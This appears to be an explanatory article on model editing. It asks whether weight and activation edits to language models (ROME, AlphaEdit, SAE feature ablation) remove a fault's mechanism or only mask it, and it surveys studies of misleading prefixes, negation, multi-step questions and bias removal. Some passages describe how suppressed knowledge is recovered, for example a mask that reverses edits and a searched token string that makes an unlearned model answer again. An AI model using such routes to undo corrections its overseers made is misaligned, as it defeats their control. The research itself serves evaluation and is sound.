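# How to tell whether an internal edit to an AI model fixed the cause of a fault or only hid it

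## What is the difference between fixing a mechanism and masking a symptom?

Model editing means changing a trained neural network's internals to alter one behaviour and leave the rest as it was. An editor changes either some of the network's weights (the numbers set by training) or the numbers the network computes while it runs. Common targets are outdated facts, social biases and harmful tendencies. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives the usual reason for editing, which is that retraining a large model from scratch to correct one fact costs far too much.

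Developers train a language model on large amounts of data instead of programming it directly, and the model acquires strategies that they cannot simply read off, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. So when a fault disappears after an edit, no one can confirm the fix by checking the source code. The edit may have removed the computation behind the fault, or it may only keep the result of that computation from showing on the inputs that someone tested.

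### The parts of a language model

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list, called the residual stream, starts as a code for the token itself, and each layer adds to its numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for each possible next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

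Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

h(new) = h(old) + a + m

Here h is the stream at one token, a is what the layer's attention heads contribute, and m is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) contributes. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it. This matters for editing because a late layer can cancel what an early layer adds while the early layer keeps adding it.

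An activation is any number that a component computes on a given input. Unlike weights, activations can change from one prompt to the next. A neuron's activation might be 0.1 when the prompt mentions a river and 3.2 when it mentions a tower.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while an MLP works on one token at a time. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) give an example small enough to trace in full in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, so that few connections remained. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quote mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote mark, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's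 signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the last token, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark. The two neurons, the head and the connections between them form a circuit, which is a set of components that carries out one behaviour.

The first matrix in an MLP expands the stream into a longer list of hidden activations, and the second, the down-projection, brings that list back to the width of the stream. Meng and colleagues treat the two matrices as a lookup table, where the hidden activations serve as a key and the down-projection returns a value for that key. In this view, the key for "Space Needle" returns a value that encodes "Seattle", among other things. A popular family of edits relies on this hypothesis about where a model stores facts.

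A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations that can be stronger or weaker. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active in response to a mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic also found features for more abstract things, such as bugs in computer code and discussions of gender bias in professions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) caution against treating such a feature as the cause of whatever goes wrong near it. A network's mechanisms consist of its weights and nonlinearities, which act on directions in activation space. A model can represent an applicant's gender without using it to score the application, so finding the representation does not show whether the model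 uses it.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation can connect a component to a behaviour. It removes the component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Gao and colleagues used averages in two tests. They first froze everything outside a small circuit at its average value, and the model still did the task. They then ablated only the circuit's nodes, leaving the rest of the network running, and performance dropped sharply.

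Activation patching is more selective. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites that layer's output with the saved one. If the prediction shifts from Rome towards Paris, the layer's output carries information about which landmark the sentence names. If the saved activations came from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead, the same experiment would find the components that track language. The choice of prompts determines what a patch can reveal, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the result does not cover the model's behaviour on other prompts. If researchers find a circuit using twenty sentence templates, they have evidence of it only for those templates until someone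 tests others.

### The main kinds of edit

The most exact kind rewrites a single weight matrix. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, can make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. It takes the key k for "Space Needle" and searches for a value v that makes the model predict "Paris" when the MLP puts it out. Then it changes the down-projection W so that k retrieves v. In the simplified form that Suresh and Hariharan give, the new matrix is

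W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, because the fraction reduces to v − Wk. For a key at right angles to k, the added term is zero, so that key retrieves what it did before. Keys that partly overlap with k get part of the change, which causes some side effects. ROME's full formula also accounts for how keys vary in Wikipedia text, to disturb the other entries as little as possible. The name "rank-one" comes from the added matrix, which has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row. A successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and inserts thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit projects each change away from the keys of facts that the editor wants to keep.

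ROME chooses v through a search that rewards the output "Paris" and penalizes changes to the model's other predictions about the Space Needle. The search does not require v to resemble the value the model would have stored if it had learned in training that the Space Needle was in Paris.

Ablation can also be an edit. An editor who suspects that one attention head causes a fault can zero that head on every input and ship the model that way.

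Clamping and steering change a model's activations while it runs, but not its weights. Clamping holds a feature at a chosen strength, while steering adds the feature's direction to the residual stream. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. Turning a feature down is the same operation with the sign reversed.

The last kind is fine-tuning with most of the network frozen. The editor picks some components and trains only those, by gradient descent, on examples of the wanted behaviour. Meng and colleagues used a version of this as a baseline, training one layer of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the edited statements themselves and ROME reached 99.8, so a test of that sort can hardly distinguish a careful rewriting of a lookup table from plain training.

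### A score with three edits

The symptom of a fault is the observable unwanted output, and the mechanism is the internal computation that produces that output across the inputs where it occurs. A repair is an edit that stops the mechanism from producing the symptom on any input, tested or untested. A mask is an edit that removes the symptom on some inputs but leaves the mechanism able to produce it.

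Suppose that a model scores job applicants by the rule

s = q + 2g

where q measures relevant qualifications and g is a bias. The model takes g from the applicant's name: 1 for names common in a favoured group, 0 for the rest. The symptom is that a favoured name earns two extra points. The mechanism is the weight of 2 on g.

Edit A deletes that weight, so s = q. Edit B keeps the weight and subtracts 2g′, where g′ equals g for names in the test set and 0 for all other names. Edit C caps the score at 1.

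| Applicant | No edit | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1, g = 1, tested name | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q = 1, g = 1, untested name | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| q = 2, g = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| q = 0, g = 1, tested name | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who checks only the first row will report three successes. Testing with new names exposes Edit B, because the score of 3 comes back, but it doesn't expose Edit C, which gives 1 to every applicant in the first two rows. A test of locality, which checks that the edit has left unrelated behaviour unchanged, exposes C because a well-qualified applicant whose score was never biased drops from 2 to 1. Edit B passes that test. The last row also exposes C, because an applicant with no relevant qualifications still gets a point for having the favoured name. The cap has not removed the bias, only hidden it among applicants who would have reached the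 cap anyway.

Another test is to undo the edit. Edits B and C leave the old weight of 2 in place, so removing the subtraction or the cap brings back the score of 3 without any new learning. Edit A has no added part to remove, so someone would have to train the model to depend on g again.

In this example, anyone can read the weight on g from the table, but in a network with billions of unlabeled weights, the editor has to infer this kind of information from tests.

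The closest real parallel is a network nearly as small. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built an autoencoder, a model that here compresses sixteen features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs them. In one set of models, features A and B shared a single axis and pointed in opposite directions along it. The experimenters froze the compressing half and trained the other half to stop reporting B. B's output stopped responding, and its score as a detector of B was 0.505, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. When they restored one number, the constant that B's output unit adds before its threshold, the score rose to 0.815.

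The recovery was partial. With false alarms held to about one per cent, the restored detector found 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B. Samanta and colleagues used a control to show that the detector had regained some of its signal and was not just producing more output. When they instead replaced B's score with its absolute value, the silent output also became active, but mostly on inputs that lacked B, and the detection score was 0.159.

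In the same experiment, removing the shared direction from the representation eliminated B, judging by B's output, but more than doubled the error on feature A, which was not the target, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. Silencing B's output left A's error unchanged, so the mask scores better on a locality test, which measures an edit's side effects.

### Three claims inside "the edit worked"

"The edit worked" can mean that the behaviour changed, that the edit was made where the mechanism is, or that the mechanism no longer produces the symptom. People often infer the second and third from the first, but evidence that the behaviour changed doesn't establish either of them.

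Changing a model's behaviour is relatively easy. Edits A, B and C all do so on the tested name, and a list of prompts is enough to confirm the change.

Showing where a fault arises takes more evidence than a successful edit. Edit C brings the tested score down by acting on the final score, which is downstream of where the bias arises. A transformer has many such downstream places because its layers add to a common stream. Meng and colleagues used ROME to test the hypothesis that middle-layer MLPs store facts, and took its success as support. They also had evidence from restoring activations in damaged runs, and the hypothesis may be right. But *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a difficulty that applies to both kinds of evidence. A module can look decisive because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, even when its own weights do not implement the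 ability in question. An intervention can also succeed through a dormant direction, which hardly varies on normal inputs but changes the output when pushed.

Repair is the strongest of the claims, and editing the right mechanism is not enough to establish it. An editor who cuts the weight on g from 2 to 1 has found the mechanism and changed the behaviour, but a favoured name still gets an extra point.

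ROME now looks like a case where the behaviour changed but the old mechanism largely survived. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied edits such as making a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. They trained a single mask that switches off selected entries in the edited matrix, and applied it to thousands of different edits. In GPT-2 XL, the mask switched off a tenth of the entries. On edits not used to train the mask, the model again preferred the old answer in 82 per cent of cases, and its top prediction matched the unedited model's in 77 per cent.

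The argument depends on the result for unseen edits. A single pattern could not supply the right old answers for these, so the answers must have been in the model all along. Holmov and colleagues attribute the edits' success to a strong signal that the edited layer writes into the stream. Later attention heads give this signal far too much weight, which keeps the original fact from getting through. When the researchers imposed the pattern before editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98 to 38 per cent, which fits this explanation.

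The experiments cover only two editing methods and three models of up to seven billion parameters. In the weakest case, ROME on Qwen2.5, the pattern reversed 68 per cent of unseen edits. A failed reversal does not show whether the edit overwrote the original information or suppressed it in a way this pattern does not lift.

### When a behaviour has several causes

The scoring rule had one cause, so each edit was either a repair or a mask. A model could instead score by s = q + 1.5g + 0.5h, where h is a second clue to the same group, such as the name of a school. An applicant with both clues then gets two undeserved points. Deleting the weight on g removes that mechanism completely, for every name, but leaves half a point from h. If the hiring test only flags gaps of at least a full point, it will no longer detect the bias. The edit therefore repairs the route through g but masks the bias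 as a whole. It is more useful to report that the edit removed three quarters of the effect.

The effects of separate causes do not always add together. Heimersheim and Nanda work through two small circuits in which components A and B feed an output C. If C needs both, disabling either one stops the behaviour, but disabling A leaves B intact, so the behaviour returns if anything restores A. If either is enough, disabling A alone changes nothing, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that A was irrelevant.

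Something like the second circuit occurs in real transformers. Researchers have found backup heads, which do little on normal runs but partly take over when an ablation removes the head that usually does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution. At that rate, deleting a head completely weakens the behaviour by only about 0.3 of what the head used to supply.

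The signal can also survive to different degrees. When Samanta and colleagues let the compressing half of their network change along with the rest, the strength with which B entered the hidden numbers fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023. Putting the old constant back then had no effect, with a detection score of 0.501, and a simple linear classifier trained on the hidden numbers did little better at 0.511. By those two measures B was gone, but more flexible classifiers still picked up traces of it.

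## Does an edited fact hold beyond the prompts used to test it?

Edit B in the scoring example failed only on names that nobody had tested. An edited fact can likewise fail on wordings that nobody has tested. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may complete one sentence about it with "Paris" and the next with "Seattle", and no test set can include every such sentence.

Tests for fact edits are more developed than tests for any other kind of edit, partly because short factual answers are easy to score. The hardest are out-of-distribution tests, which use different kinds of inputs from those used to design or select the edit. A tester can put misleading text before the question, negate the question, let the model write its answer unaided, or ask about something that follows from the edited fact.

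### How editors write a fact and score the result

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change an MLP's down-projection W so that the key k for a subject retrieves a new value v. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, treat such methods as variants of one problem. The editor looks for a change Δ that makes

‖(W + Δ)k − v‖

as small as possible for each new fact, while keeping the layer's output on a sample of other text close to what it was. ROME does this for one fact and MEMIT for many at once. AlphaEdit's projection adds a strict condition, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, write as ΔK₀ = 0. The columns of K₀ are the protected keys, which therefore retrieve exactly what they did before.

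The key comes from a single place, the last token of the subject. Since these models read from left to right, k depends on the words up to that token and on nothing after it. Other text before the subject gives a somewhat different key k′, and under the simplified ROME formula the edited matrix then returns

W′k′ = Wk′ + (v − Wk)(kᵀk′) / (kᵀk)

If the last fraction is 0.6, only 60 per cent of the change takes effect, which may be too little to outweigh the old answer. The partial overlap between keys that causes side effects on other subjects also lets an edit work on a new sentence about the same subject.

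Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the prompt used for editing. Generalization is the same measure applied to paraphrases of that prompt. A model passes either test even if it gives the new answer, "Paris", a probability of 30 per cent and the old answer, "Seattle", 29 per cent. The paraphrases also tend to be short questions, with no surrounding text that favours another answer.

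### Putting the old answer before the question

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put text that favours another answer before the test prompt. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but returns to Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first. They call an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old answer when such text precedes it.

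They built three kinds of prefix. The first is a summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article, at most three sentences long. The second repeats the old answer several times. The third is a question, written by a language model, that states the old fact, as in the Biden example. They scored the results with two metrics. OM is the share of prefixed prompts on which the model's prediction matches the old answer, and OP is the share on which the old answer is more probable than the new one.

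The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on facts from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false edits. Efficacy, generalization and locality come from the cases with a Wikipedia prefix, and the last three columns give OM. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight change, PMET is related to MEMIT, and r-ROME is a refined version of ROME.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Locality (%) | Old answer after Wikipedia text (%) | Old answer after repetition (%) | Old answer after question (%) |
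|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 80.5 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 65.3 | 47.6 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 94.1 | 86.1 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| r-ROME | 96.6 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

AlphaEdit has perfect efficacy, yet after a Wikipedia summary the model gave the old answer 72.5 per cent of the time. OP was slightly higher, at 73.6 per cent. The paraphrase test would not have predicted this pattern, because MEND has the worst generalization score but the lowest rate of return to the old answer after Wikipedia text. Locality tracks that rate more closely. PMET and AlphaEdit disturb neighbouring facts least, and their edits revert to the old answer most often after Wikipedia text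 or repetition. An edit confined to a narrow range of keys would behave this way.

Xie and colleagues tested only cases in which an earlier edit had failed, so these percentages are not failure rates for edits in general. They started with facts that the model knew, edited them with ROME, and kept those for which a prefix brought back the old answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and MEND and pooled the cases they kept. Suppose they had edited 1,000 facts and 80 had failed under at least one of the three methods. Only those 80 would enter the test. If AlphaEdit failed on 58 of them, its failure rate on the test would be 72.5 per cent, though 58 is only 5.8 per cent of the original 1,000. AlphaEdit might also fail on some of the 920 facts left out of the test. The paper gives the number of cases kept but not the number tried, so nobody can convert its percentages into an overall rate.

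The selection also affects comparisons between methods. ROME, MEMIT and MEND each contributed their own failures to the test set, while AlphaEdit was tested on cases chosen because other methods had failed on them. The sample is also small: the reported figures are consistent with 91 prefixed prompts in the Wikipedia column, of which AlphaEdit would have failed 66. With the same kind of prefix, AlphaEdit's failure rate was 53.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 72.6 per cent on the 14-billion-parameter version. On Llama with facts from another dataset, ZsRE, it was 43.7 per cent. Despite the selection, the results show that edits with near-perfect efficacy can fail in this way, across seven methods and three models.

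### Stored knowledge or copied text?

To find where the old answer comes from, Xie and colleagues patched the residual stream from the prefixed run into a run on the plain prompt, one token and one layer at a time. Patching the last token of the subject in the early layers lowered the probability of the new answer. Patching the last token of the prompt had its main effect in the late layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one.

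They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-scoring step to a state from an earlier layer to show which words score highest there. At the subject token, the prefix weakened the new answer between about layers 5 and 15, but the old answer still ranked below the new one. This fits the formula for k′ above, since a prefix comes before the subject and changes the subject's key.

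The old answer gains its lead later, through attention heads that write it to the last token. Xie and colleagues zeroed the heads whose decoded output gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, the old answer's final probability fell from 57.2 to 35.6 per cent, and the new answer's rose from 16.5 to 20.7. The heads therefore contribute to the reversal but don't fully explain it, because the old answer was still more probable without them.

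It is less clear whether these heads carry knowledge left over from before the edit. Two of the prefixes always contain the old answer, and a Wikipedia summary usually does, so a head that writes "Biden" to the last token may be copying the name from the prefix. Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into separate directions. In one head of layer 27, they selected the 5 per cent of directions whose removal most reduced the old answer. These directions had the old answer among their top five decoded words in 64 per cent of cases, and the new answer in under 5 per cent. Some of that gap comes from selecting the directions this way.

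Their experiment on unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain information, is less open to this objection. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct until it declined to answer questions about chosen topics, then searched for a string of tokens that made it answer again. Such a string need not name the answer. Heads in the late layers were also active in this experiment, and removing the top tenth of the relevant directions lowered the answer's probability from 54.0 to 29.0 per cent. The experiment used 50 prompts, all selected because the attack had worked, and tested a different kind of edit. Still, the result suggests that late heads can pass on stored information that training has only suppressed.

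### Negated and true-or-false questions

Liu and colleagues changed the words after the subject instead. In one case, an edit changes the model's answer for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The test prompt is "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Any language except English, including French, would be consistent with the edit. They also gave the model the full statement that her mother tongue is English and asked whether it was true or false. They tested nine methods on four datasets, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, and counted only exact matches with the new answer.

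These are the results for AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Dataset | New answer to plain query (%) | New answer to negated query (%) | New fact judged true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 |

A high figure in the middle column is bad, because the model is producing "English" after "is not". Wiki-Counterfact is an exception to Liu and colleagues' statement that every method collapsed on every dataset under negation. AlphaEdit gave the new answer to only 4.2 per cent of negated queries there, and the other methods stayed below 10 per cent on this model, though the edits were also less successful on that dataset's plain queries. The true-or-false scores vary by model. On Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 86.0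 per cent of plain queries but judged only 31.2 per cent of the new facts true. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model accepted both before and after the edit, so the score mostly counts judgements that changed from false to true.

They also made edits with the negated sentence, so that the model learned to produce "English" after "is not". When they tested AlphaEdit on the positive sentence, the Llama model still answered "English" in 83.0 per cent of the Multi-CounterFact cases. This is partly because the two sentences are identical up to "Darrieux". The edited layer therefore receives the same key and writes the same value at that token in both, and only later computation can take "not" into account.

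Liu and colleagues compare this with adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier name the wrong object. They argue that editing methods also search for the smallest change that produces a target output, without requiring that change to respect the meaning of the sentence. They conclude that precise editing fundamentally conflicts with full understanding. Their results support their description of the search better than this conclusion, because all nine methods steer the output towards a target. An editor could instead include negated sentences when searching for v.

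The negation results cover only edited models, and a language model that handles negation badly would fail the same test without any edit. Each model also carried up to 2,000 edits at once, so accumulated damage may explain some of the errors. The negation test is still valuable because it catches the opposite fault from the prefix test. It detects when the new answer appears after "is not", where it is false, rather than when it appears too seldom after a misleading prefix.

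### Letting the model write its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) kept the facts the same but changed how testers collect answers. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three standard question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct answers that a model had got wrong. Under the usual scoring, edits succeed about 96 per cent of the time. When the edited Llama-2-7b-chat had to answer as it would for a user, the average success rate over six methods, which did not include AlphaEdit, was 38.5 per cent. The rate varied widely by method. It was 61.1 per cent for a fine-tuning method, 58.5 for ROME, and 1.2 for GRACE, which stores its edits in an added module.

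One cause is teacher forcing, a practice borrowed from training. Suppose the right answer to a question about Grete Stern's husband is "Horacio Coppola". The tester gives the model "Horacio", regardless of what it would have written, and checks whether it predicts "Coppola" next. A model that would have begun with the wrong first name can still get credit for the surname. In normal use, the wrong name would stay in the text and influence every later word.

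Yang and colleagues isolated this effect on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b. When the prompt contained only the question, switching from teacher forcing to the model's own output lowered ROME's score from 98.5 to 96.7 per cent. With task instructions before the question, the same switch lowered it from 93.0 to 85.1 per cent. Weaker methods lost more. With instructions, the score for WISE, which keeps edits in a separate memory, fell from 83.8 to 59.2 per cent.

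For ROME, however, the usual practice of cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer did more to inflate the score, because it hides anything the model would have written next. When Yang and colleagues let the model stop by itself and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the full answers, ROME's score fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent on bare questions and from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent with instructions. Asked about April Fools' Day, one edited model answered April 1st but then added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. Another correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen but kept repeating his name.

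A user would rightly complain about either answer, but neither shows that an old fact has survived. The fall from 96 to 38.5 per cent therefore measures how usable the edited model is, not the share of edits that only hid the old fact.

### Following the consequences of an edit

A person who learns that a footballer has changed clubs will also update their belief about which league he plays in, but not about his nationality. Two benchmarks test whether edited models do the same. MQuAKE (Zhong et al., 2023) uses questions that combine an edited fact with others. RippleEdits (Cohen et al., 2024) tests whether related facts change when they should and otherwise stay the same.

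Recent editing methods still do poorly at updating related facts and at leaving other facts unchanged. When Huang and colleagues tested edits to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on RippleEdits, the share of related facts that changed as they should was 60.5 per cent for ROME, 58.2 per cent for MEMIT and 66.8 per cent for AlphaEdit. All three methods also altered many facts that should have stayed the same.

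*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-2 XL on MQuAKE after editing it with ROME. The model recalled 61.5 per cent of the edited facts when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5 per cent of the questions that needed several steps. Part of this gap is expected, because every step must be right. If each step were right 61.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the model would answer about 38 per cent of two-step questions correctly. It answered 17.8 per cent, so weak recall of single facts is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although a model this small may also lack some of the unedited facts that the questions require.

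Edits may also fail on multi-step questions because of the order of a transformer's layers. To name the head of state of Fernando Santos's country, a model must first identify Portugal and then look up its head of state. Each token passes through the layers only once, so an intermediate result that appears too late can't be used in the next lookup. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as one way ROME fails. It also reports that edits in later layers generalize badly, and that edited models sometimes give the edited answer regardless of the question, much as Liu and colleagues saw with negation. Making redundant edits instead of one roughly doubled accuracy on two-step questions, a gain of at least 15.5 percentage points, but somewhat reduced specificity and fluency.

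Zhao and colleagues found that multi-step questions engaged parts of GPT-2 Large's middle and late layers that a direct question about the same fact left inactive. The attention heads that mainly restored the intermediate answer tended to come earlier than those that mainly restored the final one. An edit planned from the direct question would miss some of these components, so they traced the circuit for the whole chain of steps and then fine-tuned only the components inside it, using a single statement of the new fact. On GPT-2 XL, this raised accuracy to 49.0 per cent on multi-step questions and 73.9 per cent on direct recall.

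That is strong evidence that ROME's edits were too narrow, but weaker evidence that the new edits hold in general. Zhao and colleagues traced the circuit with a prompt that chains together the facts in question, so the editing method was given the relevant chain in advance. A stricter test would trace the circuit using one consequence of the new fact and check the edited model on another.

Models that write out their reasoning need a further check. *CRANE* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, describes editing failures that the usual metrics miss because they don't cover the written reasoning. Its evaluation uses a language model to read the full chain of steps and judge whether the edited fact supports the answer. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that edits to weights work less well on reasoning models than on general-purpose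 ones, and that after 100 edits most methods had nearly destroyed the models' mathematical ability.

### What a wrong answer can mean

When an edited model gives a wrong answer, the old mechanism may have survived, the edit may cover too few situations, or the text in the prompt may have overridden what the model stores. Most of the scores above can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, multi-step accuracy counts only correct answers, so a model that returns the old leader of a country gets the same score as one that names a random politician.

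Failures on multi-step questions are especially hard to interpret because they also occur without any edit to the weights. *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested methods that supply the new fact in the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The new fact changes the answer to a question but not the steps needed to reach it, so the sequence of relations in the model's reasoning should stay the same. No method scored above 0.65 on a scale where 1 means an unchanged sequence. A new fact that conflicts with what the model has learned can therefore disrupt its reasoning whether it comes from the prompt or a weight edit, so a multi-step failure is not by itself evidence against editing weights.

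A tester could compare misleading prefixes on the Darrieux edit from French to English by putting a passage about French before the question in some trials and a passage about German in others. If the model answers "German" after the passage about German as often as it answers "French" after the one about French, it is probably following the prompt, with little influence from the old fact. If it answers "French" much more often, the old association is probably still contributing. If both passages weaken "English" without making either language the answer, the edit is probably too narrow. The tester should also give the unedited model the same passages, to show how easily they override a fact learned in training.

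Recovering the old answer without naming it in the prompt is clearer evidence that the old mechanism survives. Holmov and colleagues did this with a mask that reversed edits it had not been trained on.

Defenders of editing have replied mostly with better methods. *ACE* (2025) presents a method and reports that it carries a new fact through the intermediate steps of a chain. When its developers disabled the last part of the edit, activations for the intermediate entity stayed stable, while activation at the final answer fell by over 40 per cent. They call this definitive evidence. The fall shows that the disabled part was contributing to the answer. The stable activations are weaker evidence if they were measured in earlier layers, because disabling a late layer cannot change the layers before it. Those activations would have stayed stable whether or not the model was using them.

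Yang and colleagues describe their work as an examination of how the field tests its methods, and they too regard efficient edits to weights as worth pursuing. The results of Zhao and of He give some support to this view, because an edit that reaches more of the relevant computation does better on multi-step questions.

Better tests have also made ordinary fine-tuning look more competitive. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) cites reassessments in which carefully configured fine-tuning was a stronger baseline than earlier work had suggested. In Zhao's experiments, GPT-2 XL answered 25.6 per cent of multi-step questions correctly after editing with LoRA, a compact form of fine-tuning, which was twice its score with ROME. On GPT-J, ROME did better, scoring 23.2 per cent to LoRA's 9.8.

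## Does removing a bias or a harmful tendency from inside a model carry over to new situations?

A tester can check an edited fact against the answer the editor wanted, but a tendency such as gender bias or toxicity has no single correct answer, because it shows up as a rate over many outputs. For example, a hiring model's rejection of one woman isn't enough to show bias, because the rejection may be justified. To find out whether an edit has removed a tendency, a tester needs inputs on which the tendency and the proper behaviour lead to different outputs.

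### Sparse autoencoders

An editor who wants to delete a model's use of gender first has to find where the model represents it. Single neurons are poor candidates, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the sum as

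x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations, each v is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that direction on the current input, b is a constant and ε is the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. Training penalizes both a large ε and large values of f, and the penalty on f pushes most of its values to zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many directions as there are numbers in x.

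The directions come without labels, so a researcher must infer what each one represents, mostly by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its f to zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. In these SAEs, ε accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, so a researcher could ablate every gender feature on the list and still leave some information about gender in ε.

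### A classifier that confused gender with profession

Marks and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well by detecting profession or gender.

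Their editing method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features that matter. This left 67.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
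4. If needed, train the classifier further on the same data to restore lost accuracy.

They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They measured how often its output matched the person's profession and how often it matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would match the person's gender half the time.

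Because the four groups are the same size, the profession score p and the gender score g also determine the accuracy on people who fit the stereotype (p + g − 50) and on people who don't (p − g + 50). The last two columns below come from these formulas.

| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Correct on male professors and female nurses (%) | Correct on female professors and male nurses (%) |
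|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| 55 features ablated, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

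Concept bottleneck probing is a rival method that lets the classifier see only how closely a biography relates to a list of concepts.

The original classifier was right 99.3 per cent of the time on male professors and female nurses, the kinds of people it had seen in training. Testing it on more of their biographies would not have revealed the bias, or shown whether an edit had removed the bias or only hidden it. Biographies of female professors and male nurses can show both, because a classifier that still depends on gender gets them wrong. SHIFT raised accuracy on these from 24.5 to 84.5 per cent. It did as well as ablating 55 features chosen using the balanced data, even though SHIFT never uses that data.

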